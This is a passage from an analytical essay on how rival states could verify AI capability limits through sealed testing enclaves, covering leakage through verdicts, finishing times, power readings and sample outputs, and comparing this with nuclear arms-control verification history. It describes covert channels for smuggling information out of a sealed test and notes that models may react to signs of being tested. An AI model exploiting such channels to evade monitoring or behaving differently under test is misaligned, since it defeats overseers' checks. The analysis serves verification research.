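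The exit must prevent these tools from being used to steal the weights. Suppose one step in a model multiplies a list of 6,000 numbers by a table of weights. Someone who saw 6,000 sufficiently different input lists, each with its exact result, could solve for the whole table. A single task of 10,000 tokens might supply enough of these lists and results. So the exit would have to release summaries, such as how often a warning signal appeared, and hold back the raw numbers.

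According to the ICML paper, the enclaves are ready for use, but the interface still needs to be built and tested. Its conclusion about the enclaves applies to a company that invites testers in, but not to A and B, who have reason to distrust every chip available to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds a gap between the secure testing systems that are possible and those already in place.

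Inspectors also remember what they see. Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating inspectors who volunteer for it. A milder option is for the host to check inspectors' notes, as the hosts did in Norway, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much control over notes can undermine the inspectors' independence. It also recommends rotating testers so they don't grow too close to a developer. Between rivals, rotation would send more people home knowing A's secrets.

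| Design | How the methods adapt to A's model | What A learns | What B learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed procedure | It picks the best of the options B wrote in advance | The verdict, the running time and the computing used | The verdict |
| Agent in the enclave | The agent reads transcripts and writes new methods | The same | The verdict |
| Inspectors with filtered outputs | People read what the exit releases and submit new tests | The same, plus the number and timing of new tests | The verdict and the released material |

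For rival states, the agent is the most promising of these because it can adapt without anyone seeing A's model at work. A company and a friendly tester could reasonably choose the filtered outputs instead, which give the tester more to check and learn from.

### Counting the answers

A yes or no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a message with r possible values carries at most log₂ r bits. But if B chooses the questions, a series of answers can reveal much more. Suppose the enclave stored the score of A's model and B could ask whether the score was above any number B chose. If the model had completed 17 tasks, B could ask whether it was above 50, 25, 12, 19, 16, 18 and 17 in turn. The answers would be no, no, yes, no, yes, no and no, and B would have the exact score.

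Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven answers place a score within 1/128 of the scale. If the parties fix the thresholds beforehand, k answers can separate only k + 1 ranges, because the answers overlap. For example, a score above 40 must also be above 20.

| Number of yes-or-no answers | Ranges B can tell apart, choosing thresholds as it goes | Ranges B can tell apart, with fixed thresholds |
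|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 128 | 8 |

The agreement should therefore name the thresholds, and only those at which someone's obligations change. With a cap of twenty tasks in a hundred, two thresholds are enough, because scores of 13 and 28 separate "below", "cannot tell" and "above". With a fourth answer for a test that malfunctioned, each result carries at most two bits.

The states also have to add up the information leaked across all tests. Rowstron allows forty questions per session with four possible answers each, which caps the leak at 80 bits, and concludes that nobody could reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key. That holds for one session, but four sessions could leak 320 bits. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, calls for a running record of releases that nobody can roll back. An enclave that erases itself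 after each test cannot keep such a record, so each state would have to keep its own.

Repeating a test leaks information even when the thresholds never change. Suppose A's model can do 17 per cent of all such tasks and B tests it fifty times, drawing a hundred new tasks each time. About nine of the tests would return "below" and nearly all the rest "cannot tell". B could use that proportion to estimate the model's success rate to within about one percentage point. The agreement should allow a retest only when the weights change or the last result expires.

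With a limit of twelve tests a year, B would receive at most 24 bits. This is negligible compared with the size of the weights, but it is enough to convey two or three design details, such as the number of layers. B's hidden code could leak them by producing a poor result whenever a detail had a certain value. But each bit stolen this way would make a test result unreliable, because B would no longer know whether a "below" was real.

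The limit also protects B. Without it, A could submit versions of its model with different locks and learn from the verdicts which locks B's methods can open.

### What escapes besides the verdict

The finishing time can carry more information than the verdict. If a test may end at any minute of a day, hidden code could send more than ten bits by choosing among the 1,440 possible finishing times. Rowstron suggests making every reply take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not build this. A and B could agree to release the verdict at a fixed hour.

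A can also watch the machine if it is in A's building. Scher and Thiergart discuss how inspectors checking a host could measure a chip's power use from outside to judge whether it is training a model or only running one. A could use the same measurement to find out whether B's procedure includes extra training, and for how long. B could add unneeded calculations to keep the power level steady. Files need padding too, since encryption hides a file's contents but not its length. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that even the size of a developer's weights or code can be highly sensitive.

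Sample outputs are the largest leak to the inspector. A hundred tasks of 10,000 tokens each produce a million tokens, which could carry up to 17 million bits if the model's vocabulary is about 130,000 tokens. The inspector could train its own model on these transcripts. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists rebuilding a model's capabilities as a separate risk from stealing the model.

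Testers also want the probability that a model gives to each possible next token, because this reduces how often they have to repeat a question. Bucknall and colleagues note that these probabilities can reveal a design detail, the length of the list of numbers from which the model calculates them. They think legal agreements could deal with this problem when both parties are companies. A would do better to keep the probabilities inside the enclave, where B's agent could still use them.

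### When the answer is "below"

A verdict of "below" may mean that the model is weak, that B's methods failed or that something broke. For example, if the enclave ran short of memory and cut off every long answer, the scoring program would count each one as a failure.

How much a "below" should reassure B depends on how often its methods miss. Suppose B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A's model is over the limit, and that a model under the limit always gets "below". If B's methods miss one strong model in five, the chance that the model is over the limit after a "below" is

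0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 8 per cent

If they miss half, it is 18 per cent.

Running known models through the same test would expose many faults and failed methods. But if the enclave reported on each locked model separately, A would learn which ones B could unlock. So the enclave should release only one joint finding on whether the test worked. The agent could also sort A's failures by cause, and the enclave could declare the test invalid if more than an agreed number ended in a refusal or a cut-off answer.

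Some failures come from missing information. *Auditor in a box* distinguishes questions that need a more intelligent auditor from those that need more access. If B's agent does not know how to present tools to A's model, A could put its own instructions for using the model into the enclave, where the agent could read them and B's staff could not. A might write misleading instructions, so the agent would have to try the model with and without them.

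*Auditor in a box* also proposes letting anyone the system wrongly flags appeal, because evidence to clear them must exist somewhere. An appeal could work against an "above" verdict, which rests on particular successes. A could ask the enclave to check whether the model had guessed a password or copied it from B's worked examples. The post concludes that a system with appeals can err towards false alarms. But nobody would appeal against a mistaken "below", because A benefits from it and B doesn't know it is mistaken.

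Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings in general, from requests for clarification and focused investigations to temporary computer shutdowns and partial penalties. After a "cannot tell", B could start with a longer test. With four hundred tasks, only scores from 67 to 93, or about 17 to 23 per cent, would leave the result undecided. B would have to write three hundred more tasks, but it could reuse them because A would never have seen them.

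## Why no treaty has used an information barrier, and the dispute over the analogy

If states A and B signed their agreement, it would be the first treaty to rely on an information barrier. The nearest precedent is the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States and Russia ran from 1996 to 2002 with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civil nuclear sites.

### Nearly 200 meetings

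After the cold war both countries had far more plutonium than their weapons needed, and they wanted to guarantee that the surplus would not go back into warheads. They could already put material under IAEA inspection, but they could also withdraw it at any time, and the agency's usual measurements would have revealed weapon secrets. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew 2021) describes the model agreement the initiative drafted to fix this. Once a state had submitted material, the IAEA would monitor it indefinitely, or until nobody could use it for nuclear purposes.

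*Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, describes four options the negotiators considered, from least to most ambitious. The IAEA could accept only material with no secrets left in it, accept material in secret shapes as well, confirm that objects were parts of particular warheads, or follow warheads from the moment they left their missiles. The negotiators chose the second option, under which the IAEA would not check whether the material came from warheads, because they thought anything more would put too many secrets at risk. The barrier they designed, which became the AVNG, was therefore meant to recognise weapons-grade plutonium, not warheads. They did no particular work on uranium.

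In September 2002 the two governments declared the study complete and promised further talks with the IAEA, but those talks never took place. Their scientists continued without the agency and demonstrated the AVNG in 2009, after the initiative it was meant for had ended.

### The store at Mayak

Russia was meanwhile building a store for material from dismantled weapons at Mayak, in the Urals, largely with American money. Hafemeister's *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency* puts the cost of the first wing at about $500 million, of which the United States was paying 90 per cent. According to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, one American aim was to ensure that the store held only material from dismantled weapons. Attribute checks behind a barrier would have helped to confirm that.

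The United States paid for the Mayak store before it had settled what its inspectors could see, which left it little to bargain with. Hafemeister, writing around the end of 2002, still listed the monitoring rules as under discussion, with the first wing due to open the next year. According to NTI's *Mayak Production Association*, the store began accepting material only in 2006, after the governments had resolved disagreements over transparency, access and liability. By then Russia had also changed what it would store there. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, reports that the original plan was to store 50 tonnes of plutonium and some 200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, but a Russian minister cut this to 25 tonnes of plutonium because selling the uranium would earn more. Bellona adds that he was free to do so because the two countries had never signed an agreement on the form of the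 store.

In an earlier, more successful deal, the United States agreed to buy diluted uranium from Russian warheads for use in power stations. It paid $100 million in advance, which Hafemeister says made it easier for Russia to accept closer monitoring at the plants.

### Technology, cost and politics

Cost is the weakest explanation. One unofficial estimate put the Trilateral Initiative's inspections at $10 million a year, which would have been a burden for the IAEA, whose whole inspection budget was then about $80 million. But Hafemeister says a single monitoring post outside a missile factory cost roughly the same to run, and the United States kept one at Votkinsk, in Russia, from 1988 to 2001.

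Technology was more to blame. The negotiators had not decided who would supply the equipment when the initiative ended. If the IAEA built it, the two states might need 18 months to examine it, and Mayhew notes that a state that rejected a device might not explain why or return it. The negotiators preferred that the states build several copies, so that the IAEA could take one away to examine and seal the rest, but they had not worked out what would happen if an inspection found something wrong.

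Mayhew thinks the parties could probably have settled these matters with more time, and the negotiators reported "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. But they were judging their own work, and Kütt and Glaser found in 2019 that no system had yet satisfied both host and inspector. The lack of equipment that both sides could trust did not end the initiative, though it might well have held up a treaty.

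Politics ended it. Cliff and colleagues report that the Americans wanted to submit whole plutonium cores while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls, which left the two programmes out of step. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement and did not get it. Both countries also had new presidents with other priorities, and a separate agreement in 2000 to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium each had drawn attention away. (Russia has since left that agreement too. American Nuclear Society's *Russia withdraws from 25-year-old weapons-grade plutonium agreement* lists American sanctions and support for Ukraine among its reasons.)

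The best evidence for the political explanation is another treaty from 2002, in which Presidents Bush and Putin agreed to limit each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 operational warheads. It had no verification provisions. Because both governments were content not to check, they had no use for an information barrier, however good it was. Russia had also broken off talks in the mid-1990s on opening each country's stores of weapon material to the other. Hafemeister cites the analyst Matthew Bunn, who blamed Russia's tradition of secrecy, an equal reluctance among many American officials, and Washington's failure to offer Russia enough in return.

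### Research as performance

Some of the research may have served domestic politics. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, argues that Britain aimed much of its verification work at diplomacy. The Labour government of the 2000s had decided to keep nuclear weapons, and in March 2007 more than a quarter of Labour members of parliament voted against that policy. Research on dismantling warheads gave the party's leaders something to show the sceptics. Plant estimates the research budget at £2 million to £3 million a year, while the nuclear weapons programme was due to cost over £40 billion in a decade. The research budget was therefore about 0.06 per cent of the programme's cost, although Plant gives the figure as less than 0.01 per cent.

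He also sees reluctance whenever the work came close to a real commitment. In 2017 Britain, the United States, Norway and Sweden held a realistic two-week exercise at a former nuclear base. The group had promised a model verification "protocol" for others to use, but by 2018 it was promising only model "strategies".

The strongest argument against the cynical reading, that the work was for show, comes from Plant's account. Britain did far more work with the United States than with Norway, and London and Washington kept that cooperation quiet from 2000 until President Obama's second term. They would have had no reason to hide work meant for show. Plant does not accept that the cynical reading is the whole truth. But his budget figures weaken any claim that the science proved too hard, since Britain spent so little on finding out.

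### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending its verification arrangements. In 2021 Mayhew had called the treaty's consultative commission the only official forum in which Americans and Russians still discussed arms control. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's main limits, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that includes China. CGSR (2026), a research centre at the Livermore laboratory, interprets Rubio's position as setting conditions for arms control, not rejecting it. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that six months after the treaty expired, Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

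The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. But Xi Jinping left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate, which may be a small opening. A treaty that needed warhead information barriers would have to go well beyond New START, and nobody is negotiating even a replacement for New START.

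### What the history teaches about AI

People who want verified limits on AI disagree about what this record shows. Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* holds that nuclear agreements came about "largely because of technology", since rivals could not trust each other until they had the means to check. Panda (2026), a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, takes nearly the opposite view in *Trust, but P(verify)*, a September 2026 article written with James McKeon. Panda accepts that a lack of technology limited verification but thinks the main obstacles were political, and expects the same for AI.

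Both sides can cite Votkinsk. The INF Treaty banned one Soviet missile and allowed another with a similar first stage, so the treaty needed a way to tell them apart. The solution was to X-ray any container big enough to hold a banned missile, which *If you can't trust, then verify* cites as proof that verification can replace trust. But the X-ray machine was a modified commercial scanner, so once the two leaders wanted the treaty, their engineers could adapt existing equipment. No commercial information barrier exists that two rivals would trust, and the Trilateral Initiative shows that six years of political support may not be enough to develop one.

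This is why Panda and McKeon can blame politics and still urge technical work now, before an agreement looks likely. Mayhew likewise argues that without political will nobody does the technical work, so nothing is ready to use when the will appears.

The best reply is that engineers working without political direction may build the wrong thing. Cliff and colleagues quote the scholar Nancy Gallagher, who argues that such experts either avoid the central disputes or propose solutions that policymakers do not support. The AVNG partly supports her argument, since it worked in 2009 but no treaty has used it. Early technical work therefore seems necessary but far from sufficient, and it is more likely to be useful if diplomats help choose the problems.

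Panda and McKeon also criticise loose analogies, a subject that Panda and Chris LaRoche took up in a *Foreign Affairs* essay. One of their examples is that writers on AI conflate two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that civil nuclear programmes stay civil, while arms control inspectors check that a rival state is keeping an agreement. A government testing its own companies' models is closer to the IAEA's position, and it can compel those companies to cooperate. State B can't compel State A, so lessons from the IAEA may mislead it.

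### More assurance, more exposure

Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) defends a narrower use of the analogy, borrowing the methods of arms control without assuming that AI resembles nuclear weapons strategically. It builds on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough for the inspector and tolerable for the host. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

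Daley claims that in AI these problems make each other worse. Suppose B wants readings of the power used by A's data centres, to look for secret training. A agrees to hourly totals, which hide more than a continuous record would. B's analysts, who have better AI tools, use the totals to work out how many chips A has, which A did not mean to disclose. Critics in B's parliament then object that hourly totals could miss a short training run, and demand finer readings, which would disclose even more about A.

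A reply in Lawfare points to cryptographic proofs, which could give B more assurance without revealing A's secrets. This argument is strong for a single measurement but weaker for the checks around it. B must also confirm that the chips are sound, that the measured model is the one in use and that no other model exists. Each of these checks requires access to factories, data centres or records. Daley's example, a rule that states must declare large training runs, depends almost entirely on such checks.

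Daley also assumes that both sides want the bargain. A state that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has no reason to sign, even if compliance could be verified.

### The hopeful reading

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* is more optimistic. Baker reviewed three families of nuclear agreements and found that the strongest verification system in each had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors had missed serious violations, as in Iraq, which came close to a bomb despite inspections. Each strong system grew out of a weaker one, so Baker recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments can extend quickly when they want to. Many objections to inspecting AI have nuclear precedents. For instance, data centre locations may be sensitive, but Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases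 were.

One of Baker's sample rules is close to the agreement between A and B. It would require developers to stop training a model once its hacking ability reached a set level on an objective benchmark. Baker concludes that verifying such rules could become no harder than the verification problems nuclear arms control has managed, if someone first develops secure, affordable ways to inspect AI chips without exposing what runs on them.

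Baker's argument depends mostly on that condition. The successes Baker counts came from measuring missiles, tracking civil nuclear material and listening for explosions. None came from measuring a secret object behind a barrier, the part of nuclear verification most like testing a secret model. The condition was still unmet in 2025, when Baker and colleagues surveyed the options in far more detail. The nuclear record is good evidence that rivals will accept inspectors and share sensitive locations, but it includes no treaty that met Baker's condition.

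Baker's other caveat may matter less now. In 2023 AI security was a fairly low priority for governments, so Baker expected them to accept only verification that was less costly than what they had accepted for nuclear weapons. Baker thought this could change as the risks became more pressing.

### Decades and months

Warheads change slowly enough for slow research to stay useful. British and American scientists could practise on the Chevaline warhead, a 1970s design, as Britain took it apart in the early 2000s. Plant says that many lessons of the 1967 field test still hold, and that Britain's next warhead could remain in service into the last quarter of this century. Rockwood and Shea argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the Trilateral Initiative's model agreement could also still serve as the basis for a new one.

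Negotiators would have much less time to agree on tests for AI than for warheads. If the six-year Trilateral Initiative had begun in 2019 with GPT-2, which later served as a stand-in in the first enclave trial, it would have ended in 2025 with models that could write software and use other programs on their own. By the end of an 18-month review of the equipment, most of the models it was meant to test would have been replaced. Test methods become outdated just as fast, since a new version of a model may react to signs of a test that the previous version largely ignored.

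A and B could deal with some of this by fixing only the parts that change slowly, such as the enclave, the form of the verdict and the rules for retesting, and renewing the tasks and elicitation methods at every inspection. The Trilateral Initiative similarly fixed three questions about plutonium and left the mass threshold to be set at each site. But agreeing on the fixed parts still takes time, and Daley expects a bargain to be most plausible while neither side can be sure that its lead will last. That period could easily be shorter than six years.
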